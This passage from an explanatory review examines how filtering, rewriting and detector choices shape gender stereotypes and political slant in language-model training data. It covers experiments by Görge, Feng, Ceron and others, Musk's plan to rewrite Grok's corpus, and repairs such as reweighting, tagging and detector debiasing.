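Görge and colleagues also wrote a simpler test, which did show an effect. Each model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a ..." 100 times for each of 20 occupations, half of them stereotypically female and half stereotypically male. The table gives the percentage of gendered words that were female, converted from the published scores. Each cell lists the results for the original model, the model fine-tuned on uncleaned text and the model fine-tuned on checked swaps, in that order.

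| Model | Stereotypically male jobs | Stereotypically female jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 36 / 29 / 65 | 78 / 85 / 95 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 25 / 19 / 51 | 73 / 72 / 87 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 21 / 20 / 47 | 71 / 60 / 74 |

For male-stereotyped jobs, the cleaned text brought both Llama models close to an even split, and this time uncleaned text did not have the same effect. For female-stereotyped jobs, the cleaned text pushed all three models further towards women. The researchers call the overcorrection in the largest model minimal, since 74 per cent is close to the original 71. But fine-tuning that model on uncleaned text lowered the figure to 60 per cent, 14 points below the result with cleaned text.

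The one-way swaps probably explain much of this. The program replaced male words with female ones whatever the occupation, so it could turn a male engineer into a female engineer, but it could also turn a male nurse into a female nurse, which removes an example that contradicts a stereotype. The simple swaps, which probably left female words in the majority, pushed the largest model further, to 64 per cent female for male-stereotyped jobs and 85 per cent for female-stereotyped ones.

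The cleaning appears to have weakened the link between gender and occupation while making the models write about women more often overall. In the largest model, the gap between the two kinds of job was 40 percentage points after training on uncleaned text and 27 after training on checked swaps. It also narrowed in the smaller models, although Qwen3's figure of 95 per cent for female-stereotyped jobs left little room for a wide gap.

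### Why cleaning helped so little

Görge and colleagues suggest that their corpus was too small. The cleaned text had 18.7 million tokens, while the first OLMo model trained on 2.46 trillion. Size alone does not fully explain the result, because a similar amount of uncleaned text greatly changed the largest model's RedditBias score, and the swaps clearly changed its assumptions about jobs. The amount of cleaning may matter more. The filter removed only 2.6 per cent of the gender-related sentences as stereotypes, and some of those were false positives. Even a more thorough filter might not be enough, since Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that text can pass a document-level filter and still transmit bias.

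Their second explanation is that the models had already learned the stereotypes in pretraining. Fine-tuning on text without a stereotype only stops exposing the model to it, and does not teach the model that the stereotype is false. Yahia and colleagues' finding that stereotypes appear early and persist supports this explanation, as do experiments that balance the text before training starts.

Trhlik and colleagues, whose toxicity experiments used a small model trained from scratch, also tried counterfactual augmentation. Their corpus contained twice as many male words as female ones. They added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which enlarged the corpus by 59 per cent, and trained a new model on it. As a control, they trained another model on a corpus enlarged with copies of random sentences. Both models lost a similar amount of language ability, but the swapped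 copies clearly reduced the preference for stereotypes while the random copies reduced it only slightly. The result held across different random seeds.

In another version, a language model rewrote the corpus, randomly changing references to gender and race. Training on the rewritten text reduced stereotyping further and slightly improved language ability. These results favour early intervention, but they come from the same kind of small model, tested only on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

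These results also don't prove that fine-tuning is too late to reduce stereotypes. Trhlik and colleagues continued training BERT, an older and much smaller model than Llama 3.1, on Wikipedia text with swapped copies, and its stereotype scores fell. The scores fell less when they used the same text without swaps but randomly disabled more of the network during training. A fair test of timing would apply the same swaps to the same model before and after pretraining, with an uncleaned control each time.

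### Benchmarks that disagree

The third explanation is that the two benchmarks measure different things. HONEST counts hurtful completions, while CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of two ready-made sentences, so a model can improve on one and get worse on the other. This happened when Görge and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama on uncleaned text. Its HONEST score improved from 0.208 to 0.146, but its CrowS-Pairs score moved slightly further from the ideal, from 0.638 to 0.644.

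Even benchmarks with similar designs can disagree. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models, each with 1 billion parameters, that differed only in their pretraining text. In one corpus, keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 1.85 percentage points but raised the StereoSet score by 1 point. In another, the same kind of filter raised the scores by 3.7 and 2 points, respectively. None of these filters targeted stereotypes, so the results show that ordinary quality filtering can have unpredictable side effects.

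Chance could account for part of these differences. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten smaller models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.94 points, more than any of the changes from quality filtering described above. Their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. A 2-point difference between one filtered and one unfiltered model is therefore very weak evidence that filtering had an effect.

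Disagreement between benchmarks could hide a real benefit of cleaning, but it could equally give the false appearance of one. The occupation test is easier to interpret because it measures how often the model writes about women and men, which is what the swaps changed. However, it covers only 20 jobs and one kind of sentence.

### Reducing one bias and worsening others

A treatment aimed at gender bias may also affect how a model handles race or religion. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four treatments to ten trained models. One added an instruction to avoid stereotypes, two altered the models' internal activity, and one edited their weights. The researchers aimed each treatment at gender, race, religion or profession, then used StereoSet to measure bias in all four categories.

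The treatments significantly improved the targeted score in 20.6 per cent of 160 experiments, but significantly worsened scores for untargeted biases in 31.5 per cent of cases. When race was the target, for example, the score for profession fell by an average of 3.2 points out of 100. The researchers attribute this to overlap in how models represent these concepts, since texts about religion often also concern gender roles or ethnicity.

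The score in this study combines a model's preference for stereotypes with its ability to recognise a sensible continuation, so a treatment that makes the model less coherent can lower the score even if the model stereotypes no more than before. For example, a model that recognises sensible continuations 90 per cent of the time and prefers the stereotype in 60 per cent of pairs scores 90 × 40/50, or 72. If it recognises them only 80 per cent of the time and its preference stays the same, it scores 64. The religion results are based on only 78 examples, so a few changed answers can move them noticeably.

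Chand and colleagues did not test data filtering, which could behave differently because it changes what a model learns in the first place. The closest evidence comes from the models that Yahia and colleagues compared. Removing Reddit posts from one pretraining corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50 per cent on both benchmarks, while the race score rose on one and fell on the other. Removing a collection of instruction examples lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance. These shifts may be partly chance, because there was only one model per corpus and scores vary so much between seeds, but they are a reason to measure other biases as well as the one a filter targets.

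## Studies of political slant, where the standard of bias is disputed

Stereotype tests have an agreed ideal, that a model should not prefer the stereotyped sentence, but there is no agreed ideal for political slant. Readers on the left and the right may each find the other side's newspaper biased and their own fair, so anyone who builds a slant detector has to choose whose judgements to train it on.

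### What "biased" means in a news-bias dataset

Several news-bias classifiers are trained on the BABE dataset (Bias Annotations By Experts). In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) collected 3,700 sentences on 12 controversial topics from 14 US news platforms. They looked only for bias by word choice, where the writer could have referred to the same thing in different words. The "biased" label therefore doesn't indicate whether a sentence is left-wing, right-wing or false, and a sentence that misleads by leaving something out can count as unbiased.

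The experts were master's students with high grades, whom the researchers trained to recognise slanted wording and to set their own politics aside. They met weekly at first to discuss their labels, and the researchers kept a label only if the annotator could explain it. Five experts rated each sentence, and the majority decided its label. Of 1,700 sentences rated by both groups, the crowdworkers' majority called 60 per cent biased and the experts' majority 44 per cent, so changing only the annotators changed the standard considerably.

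Even the experts often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since about half the sentences were labelled biased, this implies that two experts picked at random would disagree on roughly three sentences in ten. Taking the majority vote removes this disagreement from the labels, as the yes-or-no cutoff did for toxicity ratings. Training can also make annotators agree more without making them neutral, and Spinde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee neutrality.

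To get more training text, they labelled about 129,000 headlines by source. They counted a headline as biased if it came from a partisan outlet and as neutral if it came from an outlet with high journalistic standards, regardless of its wording. This raised their BERT classifier's score from 0.789 to 0.804, a gain about the size of the margin of error.

Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2025), in *To Bias or Not to Bias*, trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on BABE and reported an F1 of 0.93, against 0.84 for an earlier detector. The earlier detector flagged a sentence noting that the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had embraced the term "Democratic socialism". The new detector did not flag the sentence, which BABE's experts considered unbiased. The earlier detector may have learned to treat political vocabulary as bias, much as toxicity classifiers learned to treat the word "gay" as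 abuse.

The figure of 0.93 may be too high. Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026), in *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, trained the same base model on BABE with a method that needs less computation and got 0.85, but they could not tell whether the training or the testing explained the difference. Ghosh and colleagues say they trained their published model on the full dataset, and also that they tested on held-out fifths of it. If they tested the published model, its training data already included the test sentences and their labels.

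Fahs and colleagues then ran their BABE-trained detectors on BASIL, a set of 300 news articles whose annotators also marked informational bias, meaning facts that a writer selects to sway the reader. Every detector's score fell by 15 to 21 points, and the best dropped from 0.85 to 0.70. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the change in definition, because BASIL also covers different events and the researchers had to convert marked phrases into sentence labels. A developer who filtered news with one of these detectors would mainly remove loaded wording, and calmly written but one-sided reporting would tend to stay in the corpus.

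### From partisan text to partisan detectors

A detector depends on both its labels and the pretrained model it is built on, which was trained on a great deal of political writing. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether the slant of that writing affects the detector even when the labels stay the same.

The researchers assembled six corpora of similar size, three from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and three from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning Reddit forums, with the non-political forums serving as the centre. They used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text, so the remaining text was partisan but mostly civil, and a toxicity filter would have removed little more. They then trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 further on each corpus.

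To see whether the models' leanings changed, the researchers used the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on a social scale from liberal to conservative and an economic scale from left to right, each running from −10 to 10. RoBERTa filled in the blank in "I ... with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another model judged whether the reply agreed with it.

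The models generally moved left or right to match the slant of the text they were trained on. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, but most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news, and training on a larger amount of partisan text did not push it to the extremes. Critics of the questionnaire find its statements vague and its scoring tilted towards libertarian answers, but the next experiment does not depend on it.

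For that experiment, Feng and colleagues turned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions into detectors. They trained all five on the same labelled examples of hate speech and false political claims, with the same settings, so any difference between the detectors had to come from the partisan text or from chance.

The detectors had almost the same overall scores on hate speech, with balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless text) ranging from 88.3 to 88.8 per cent on the dataset of attacks on identity groups. Differences appeared when the researchers separated the examples by target. The table gives each detector's score in per cent.

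| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

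Both left-trained detectors were better than both right-trained ones at detecting hatred of Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and women, by up to about two points. The reverse was true for hatred of white people. Feng and colleagues describe right-leaning models as better on dominant groups in general, but their results for men don't fit that pattern, because the detector trained on right-leaning news did best and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit content did worst.

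On false claims, the right-trained detectors tended to be more accurate than the left-trained ones for left-leaning media, and less accurate for right-leaning media. Averaged over five left-leaning outlets, the right-trained detectors scored 88.0 per cent and the left-trained ones 86.9. Over five right-leaning outlets, the right-trained detectors scored 89.3 per cent and the left-trained ones 91.0. In one pair of examples, the right-trained detectors accepted a claim by Donald Trump about crime and the left-trained detectors accepted one by Bernie Sanders about water prices, though the dataset labels both claims false.

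Results for single outlets are much less reliable. On Breitbart, a right-wing site, the detector trained on left-leaning Reddit scored lowest, at 80.4 per cent, and the one trained on left-leaning news scored highest, at 91.3 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 46 Breitbart items, in which case the two detectors' scores would differ by five items.

This is good evidence that a slant in ordinary, civil text can affect a detector without affecting its labels. However, it comes from a small 2019 model, and the effects were modest. The scores also combine missed hate speech with false positives, so they can't be used to tell whose harmless text a filter would delete. The researchers did not test the full feedback loop, which would have required using the detectors to clean a corpus for another model.

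The researchers combined the partisan detectors into one, which raised balanced accuracy on the first hate-speech dataset to 90.2 per cent, from 88.8 for the best single detector. They attribute the gain to the mix of perspectives. But combining several models often helps even when the models share a viewpoint, and the comparison did not include a combination of detectors with the same leaning.

### Where a language model puts the centre

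When the detector is a prompted language model, its answers depend on where it places the centre. In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 classify news articles as left, right, centre or uncertain. One of their two datasets consists of 1,022 sets of three articles about the same event, one for each leaning. GPT-3.5 labelled 60.5 per cent of the left-leaning articles centrist. It made that mistake less often with right-leaning articles in both datasets, and it recognised them far more often than left-leaning ones.

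Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 leans left politically and so treats left-leaning text as normal. They assume that its errors come from this leaning rather than from a general inability to judge articles. The pattern varied by topic and reversed on some.

The labels could also produce part of this pattern. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that the larger of the two datasets labels articles by outlet, so a plain report in a left-leaning newspaper counts as left-leaning. A model that calls such a report centrist may be right. The wording may matter too, since Lin's team noticed that left-leaning articles tended to show their slant late in the text.

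But Ceron and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with better labels and newer models. They tested a combination of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 on news articles that expert annotators had judged one by one. It correctly identified 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, and often labelled the left-leaning articles it missed as neutral. On 145 documents drawn mostly from web text, the gap was narrower, at 89 per cent for right-leaning documents and 81 per cent for left-leaning ones.

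Such a detector could create the slant it is supposed to remove. Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles, and a developer deletes every article the detector labels as slanted. If the detector identifies slanted articles at the rates for news and labels all those it misses as neutral, 41 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 25 per cent of the right-leaning ones remain. The cleaned corpus then has 1.6 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one.

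Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 continue news articles and then classify the results. It rated about 70 per cent of its own text as centrist, while comparing the same text with real articles on the event put only about 15 per cent in the centre. Giving GPT-3.5 three articles on the event for reference brought its ratings closer to that comparison.

Models can also misjudge how strong an opinion is. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three open models with 7 billion parameters label 280 tweets about abortion. Human labellers had marked 67.5 per cent of the tweets as opposing abortion. With a neutral prompt, Mistral and Qwen2.5 each put the figure at 43.9 per cent and Zephyr put it at 27.9 per cent, and all three moved tweets into the no-stance category. Adding instructions about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate to 37.1 per cent. Reasoning before answering raised Mistral's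 estimate to 53.9 per cent but made Qwen2.5 less accurate.

Kotte calls this neutrality bias. A tendency to miss conservative opinions in particular could also lower the figure, and data from a single topic on which most tweets take one side cannot show which explanation is right. In Lin's results, by contrast, the model softened left-leaning text. A general tendency to choose neutral labels would fit both results, but the models and tasks differ too much to establish that there is one.

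On hate speech, by contrast, the same models often flagged harmless tweets. Mistral labelled 60 per cent of them as hateful and Qwen2.5 labelled 53 per cent. Zephyr classed 43.0 per cent of all the tweets as hateful, which matched the human figure exactly, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 32 per cent of the hateful tweets and flagged 24 per cent of the harmless ones, errors that a developer who checked only the total would not have seen.

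### Political text in training corpora

If a model learns what counts as the political centre from its training text, the political make-up of that text matters. Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from the training corpora of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Their combined detector classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with neutral including everything unrelated to politics.

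| Corpus | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preferred answers | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

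Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus, and the true ratios may be higher because the detector misses more of the left-leaning ones. The imbalance is larger in the Pile and RefinedWeb, which the researchers call the least curated, than in the more heavily filtered Dolma 3. This doesn't suggest that cleaning created the imbalance, although the corpora also draw on different sources.

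The counts still depend on a disputed standard. The detector's instructions listed "death tax" as right-leaning language and "estate tax" as left-leaning, although "estate tax" is the tax's official name in the United States. Whether an unequal count is a bias also depends on the ideal it is compared with, such as equal numbers, the views of voters or the views of people who write online. Ceron and colleagues decline to recommend equal numbers, because giving every opinion equal space would mean including defenses of Nazism.

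They next compared the corpora with the models' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For each issue, a smaller detector counted documents for and against a policy. They gave the models 239 statements from European voting guides, using 72 versions of each statement and repeating each version 30 times to separate consistent stances from random answers. Across seven pairings of a model with its data, the average correlation was 0.88 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Six of the seven correlations were statistically significant. The exception was for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers.

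These strong correlations do not establish that a model's own pretraining corpus is the source of its opinions. Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per issue, and the plausible range for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The four corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model's opinions correlate with one corpus at 0.88, they must correlate at 0.71 or more with any other corpus that similar to the first, even one the model was never trained on.

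Correlation also ignores how strong opinions are. A model whose opinions were half as strong as those in its corpus could still score a perfect 1, so the figure does not show how far a developer could move a model by changing the mix of documents. Measuring that requires an experiment that changes the text. Feng's team ran one on a small scale, and most of the movements were small. The timing does support pretraining text as the source of the slant, since OLMo 3 already leaned in the same directions before fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues call the link associative and ask developers to document what their corpora contain.

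### Musk's plan for Grok

In June 2025 Elon Musk proposed a much more drastic correction. He had complained that Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, was "parroting legacy media". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, xAI would use the next version of Grok to rewrite that corpus, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain the model on the result. Musk also asked users of the social network X to send in "divisive facts" for the training, by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but true.

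This was only an announcement, and The Decoder does not report that xAI had rewritten a corpus or trained a model on one. It documents a different kind of intervention. In February 2025, for example, an xAI employee changed Grok's standing instructions so that it would ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. The company confirmed this, said the employee had acted without authorisation, and reversed the change.

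In October 2025 Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written with AI as an alternative to Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly all of its 885,279 articles with Wikipedia's. (Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise.) They found that 56 per cent of the articles carried a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, articles with the notice averaged 0.90 and those without it averaged 0.77. Articles about elected officials and controversial topics differed more from Wikipedia than other articles did.

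The sources changed more than the text. Wikipedia's editors rate outlets as reliable, unreliable or unfit to cite at all. Outlets in the last group appeared in 5.5 per cent of Grokipedia's articles and 0.6 per cent of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, and Wikipedia never did. Musk rejects the judgement of Wikipedia's editors, so their ratings are a disputed standard too. But Grokipedia also had a larger share of very poor sources under a separate set of reliability ratings, though these sources made up only 0.03 per cent of its citations.

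These measurements cover a website's wording and citations. They do not show how many articles are wrong or which way they lean. An encyclopedia written by Grok is also not evidence that xAI has retrained Grok on rewritten text.

### Correcting a slant, and who decides

Developers choose a corpus's sources and filters, so leaving the corpus alone keeps whatever slant those choices produced. This case for correction does not depend on Musk's politics. Every corpus that Ceron's team examined leaned the same way, and Feng's detectors inherited a slant from text that no toxicity filter would have removed. Such slant could affect elections, since Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that about 13 per cent of eligible UK voters may have used conversational AI to inform their choices.

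Some errors can also be corrected without agreement about values. Statistics can show whether crime reached a record level in a given year, and a detector that is less likely to flag one party's false claims than the other's has a fault that anyone can measure. If a developer finds that a corpus repeats a factual error, it is hard to defend deleting or keeping the error because the correction would please one side.

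Musk's plan goes well beyond such cases because the same model would rewrite the text, judge the result and then learn from it, with no outside check. GPT-3.5 rated most of its own writing as centrist. A newer model might be fairer, but its own judgment would not be enough to establish that its rewriting is neutral. The theory of verified loops predicts that repeated selection brings a model to its verifier's beliefs, whether or not they are true. A retrained Grok would probably agree with the rewritten corpus, but that agreement would not be evidence that the rewriting was correct.

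"Missing information" is an especially open-ended instruction, because every text leaves out most of what could be said about its subject. The left and right tend to disagree about which omissions matter, and BABE's trained annotators often disagreed even about wording, which is simpler to judge.

Rewriting also removes the disagreements that could expose a mistake. In an ordinary corpus, one newspaper's false statement appears alongside other papers' denials, and a model trained on both can at least learn that people dispute it. If one model rewrites every article, its consistent mistakes appear everywhere as though all the sources agreed. Feng and colleagues warn that even ordinary filtering of political text risks censorship and excluding some people from political participation. xAI could reverse the February change by restoring a few lines of instructions, but a preference spread through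 millions of rewritten documents would be much harder to find, and harder still to remove from a model trained on them.

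## Repairs that have been tested

A developer who finds that a filter has skewed a corpus has four more modest options than rewriting it: giving extra weight to some of the remaining data, tagging text instead of deleting it, retraining the detector, or choosing what to delete based on how it affects the model. Researchers have tried all four, but most of the experiments measured toxicity or safety and did not compare how the finished models treat different groups.

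### Weights for what the filter left

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) gives the clearest example from a released product. OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from the hundreds of millions of captioned images it had gathered to train its image generator. It preferred to delete too much, because teaching a model something new later is easier than removing what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of those pictures did not break OpenAI's rules.

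To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had made "woman" 14 per cent less frequent and "man" 6 per cent less frequent. OpenAI suggests that the original dataset may show women in sexual contexts more often and that the classifiers may also be biased, but these causes cannot be separated using the word counts.

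If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50 to 47.8 per cent of their combined total. That change is small compared with the one in the pictures of chief executives, although OpenAI gives no count for those. The filters may have removed pictures of women much more often in some categories than in others, or the model may have exaggerated the imbalance in its data, as the first OLMo model did with occupations.

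OpenAI corrected the imbalance by weighting the remaining images. In its simplified example, a dataset is half cat pictures and half dog pictures, and a filter removes 50 per cent of the cat pictures and 75 per cent of the dog pictures. Twice as many cat pictures as dog pictures remain, so the developer counts each dog picture twice in training.

Real images don't come sorted into such categories, so OpenAI trained another classifier to find the weights without a list of groups to protect. The company drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained the classifier to guess which dataset each image came from. If the classifier gives an image an 80 per cent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, images like it are four times as common there as in the filtered data, so the image gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4.

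The classifier has to be fairly crude. One that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every surviving image the same weight, which corrects nothing. That weight would be 0.95, because every survivor appears in both datasets and removing 5 per cent of the images makes each survivor a slightly larger part of what is left. A cruder classifier groups an image with similar-looking ones, including ones the filter removed, and gives it a weight of 4 when the filter has removed about three quarters of such images. OpenAI used a simple classifier built on a small version of CLIP.

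The weights brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" to within 1 per cent of their original values. After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights, its pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had revealed the problem, though OpenAI gives no figures for this. The weights were meant only to undo the filter's effect, so a successful repair would still leave a model that draws more male chief executives than female ones.

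Weights cannot bring back anything that the filter removed completely. If a filter deletes every picture of breastfeeding, there are none left to give extra weight. Even when some pictures survive, they may be unrepresentative. Extra weight on office portraits can restore the number of women in the data, but it cannot teach the model what the deleted pictures showed. In the hypothetical corpus used earlier, extra weight likewise restores the dialect's share, but only by training the model more often on the surviving documents, not on the harmless ones that the filter deleted. Counterfactual augmentation, which reduced stereotyping in a small model, creates new text, but swapping "he" for "she" cannot recreate a dialect's grammar.

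Large weights may also encourage memorisation. OpenAI found that its models sometimes reproduced training images, mostly ones with many near-duplicates in the data. Giving an image a weight of 4 has much the same effect as including it four times. OpenAI does not report whether the weights caused copying.

For the next version, DALL·E 3, OpenAI made the filters less strict. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. Loosening the filters addresses the cause of the bias directly and keeps images that weights could not have restored. But it also lets more sexual and violent material into training, so the developer has to rely more on later safeguards. DALL·E 3 had several, including ChatGPT's refusal of some requests.

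### Tags in place of deletion

Tagging keeps all of the training text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared it with filtering and three other methods. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. They scored every sentence with Detoxify, the open toxicity classifier, and put a "good" marker before sentences with low scores and a "bad" marker before the rest. To generate text, they started the model with the good marker and prevented it from writing either marker.

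The average toxicity score of the model's writing fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with tags. Filtering ranked first or second on each of the study's three tasks, but in the toxicity task it made the model less accurate at predicting the last word of a passage, while tagging slightly improved accuracy. Two methods that reweighted text by its toxicity score reduced toxicity only slightly and considerably weakened the model's general abilities. OpenAI's weights were instead meant to undo a filter's side effects.

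Models given tags only in the last half or last tenth of training wrote more toxic text than the model given tags throughout. That model also resisted hostile prompts better than an ordinary one, but its toxicity was still rising after ten rounds in which another model searched for prompts that would make it write toxic text.

Detoxify both assigned the tags and graded the results, so its own mistakes cannot show up in the scores. Dorn and colleagues found that it often treats reclaimed slurs as insults. Korbak and colleagues also set a very strict threshold, apparently a toxicity score of 0.00056, so many harmless sentences were probably tagged as bad. They kept toxic text partly because earlier work had found that filtering can amplify social bias, but their main results are averages that do not show whether tagging avoids this.

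Even if flagged documents are tagged and kept, wrong tags probably still carry the detector's bias into the model's output, at least when the model writes freely. If the developer of the hypothetical corpus does this, the dialect makes up 1 per cent of the whole corpus, 0.79 per cent of the documents marked good and 3.1 per cent of those marked bad. A model that learned these proportions exactly and always started from the good marker would write in the dialect 0.79 per cent of the time, the same share that filtering leaves.

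The tagged model should still have an advantage, because it has learned from all 10,000 dialect documents. It may understand a user who writes in the dialect better than a filtered model would, even if it seldom writes that way. A developer could check both effects by measuring how well the model predicts harmless dialect text with and without the good marker. A much higher perplexity with the marker would mean that the model has learned the dialect but is less likely to produce it when the marker is present.

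PaLM 2 is the best-known commercial model trained with tagging. Google based its toxicity markers on Perspective's scores and, as Korbak and colleagues point out, got good results by marking only a fraction of the pretraining data. Google advertises "built-in control over toxic generation" and says that PaLM 2 is better than its predecessor at classifying toxic text in several languages. Keeping toxic text in the corpus may have contributed to this improvement, since filtered models in other experiments became worse at recognising toxicity, but PaLM 2 also differed from its predecessor in many other ways.

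Outsiders cannot check how Google's toxicity markers affected different groups. *Dolma* notes that Google did not report the threshold or whether it scored sentences or whole documents, and that its description of the markers is too brief for others to reproduce them. Google published counts of how often some identities appear in the data, but those counts don't show how often text about each identity received a toxicity marker.

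### Correcting the detector

If the detector were accurate for every group, neither weights nor careful tagging would be needed. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether automatic methods could correct a detector trained on biased labels. They used 86,000 tweets from the larger of the two collections in which Sap's team had earlier found bias against African American English (AAE).

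One method trains two models together. The first receives only the suspected sources of bias, such as the number of swearwords in a tweet or the probability that it is in AAE. The second receives the whole tweet, and the training encourages it to learn whatever the first cannot predict. The developer then discards the first model. A version aimed at swearwords reduced false positives on harmless tweets that contained them, but it lowered overall accuracy from 94.2 to 89.7 per cent and raised the false positive rate on tweets mentioning minorities from 10.2 to 14.0 per cent.

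The other method removes examples that a model classifies too easily, on the theory that they can be classified by a superficial clue. When the researchers kept only the hardest third of the tweets, the correlation with toxic labels fell from 0.67 to 0.58 for swearwords and from 0.04 to 0.01 for neutral identity words such as "gay". A detector trained on these tweets was about as accurate as the original and produced fewer false positives on tweets with neutral identity words, but it improved little on tweets with swearwords.

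In the easiest third of the tweets, both kinds of word were more closely tied to toxic labels than in the full collection, yet a detector trained on that third made fewer false positives on both. It was also a worse detector overall. So weakening an association in the data does not reliably weaken it in the model, even when the model is a small classifier and the researchers control all of its training data.

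Detectors corrected by these methods still flagged some dialects disproportionately, so Zhou and colleagues tried changing the labels. They used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets that annotators had labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If the detector judged the translation harmless, they relabelled the original tweet as harmless. A new detector trained on the corrected labels was less biased by dialect and by the author's race than those produced by the automatic methods.

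The researchers call this a proof of concept. The procedure relies on the original detector, which may also mislabel the translation, for example if a harmless swearword remains in it. GPT-3 could also soften a real insult, and the tweet would then wrongly be labeled harmless. And the procedure accepts an AAE tweet only if its translation into white-aligned English passes, which makes that dialect the standard.

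More recently, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested whether training a detector on more dialect is enough to correct its bias. They studied filters that check prompts for image generators, and had GPT-5.4 convert 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties. One public filter wrongly flagged 15.6 per cent of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4 per cent in AAE and 43.8 per cent in Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican Americans, but only 8.0 per cent in Jamaican English. Random typing errors had little effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the differences.

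No single threshold adjustment would fix all such filters, because OpenAI's moderation service made the opposite mistake. It caught 30.0 per cent of toxic prompts in standard English but 26.9 per cent in AAE and 25.4 per cent in Jamaican English.

Kim and colleagues then retrained a filter with the same design as the first one, keeping the amount of training data fixed and varying the share written in dialect. They divided the data into 12 groups, one for each combination of six varieties of English with toxic or harmless prompts. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a rare group's errors hardly count. They tried two alternatives. Balanced sampling shows the model equal numbers of examples from each group at every step, repeating the rare ones. Worst-group training also makes the model concentrate on whichever group it is currently least accurate on. The table gives the accuracy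 for the worst group and the average difference in false positive rate between the dialects and standard English.

| Training data and method | Worst group's accuracy | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English only | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% standard, ordinary training | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 99.5% standard, balanced sampling | 90.8% | 3.0 points |
| 99.5% standard, worst-group training | 91.5% | 2.9 points |
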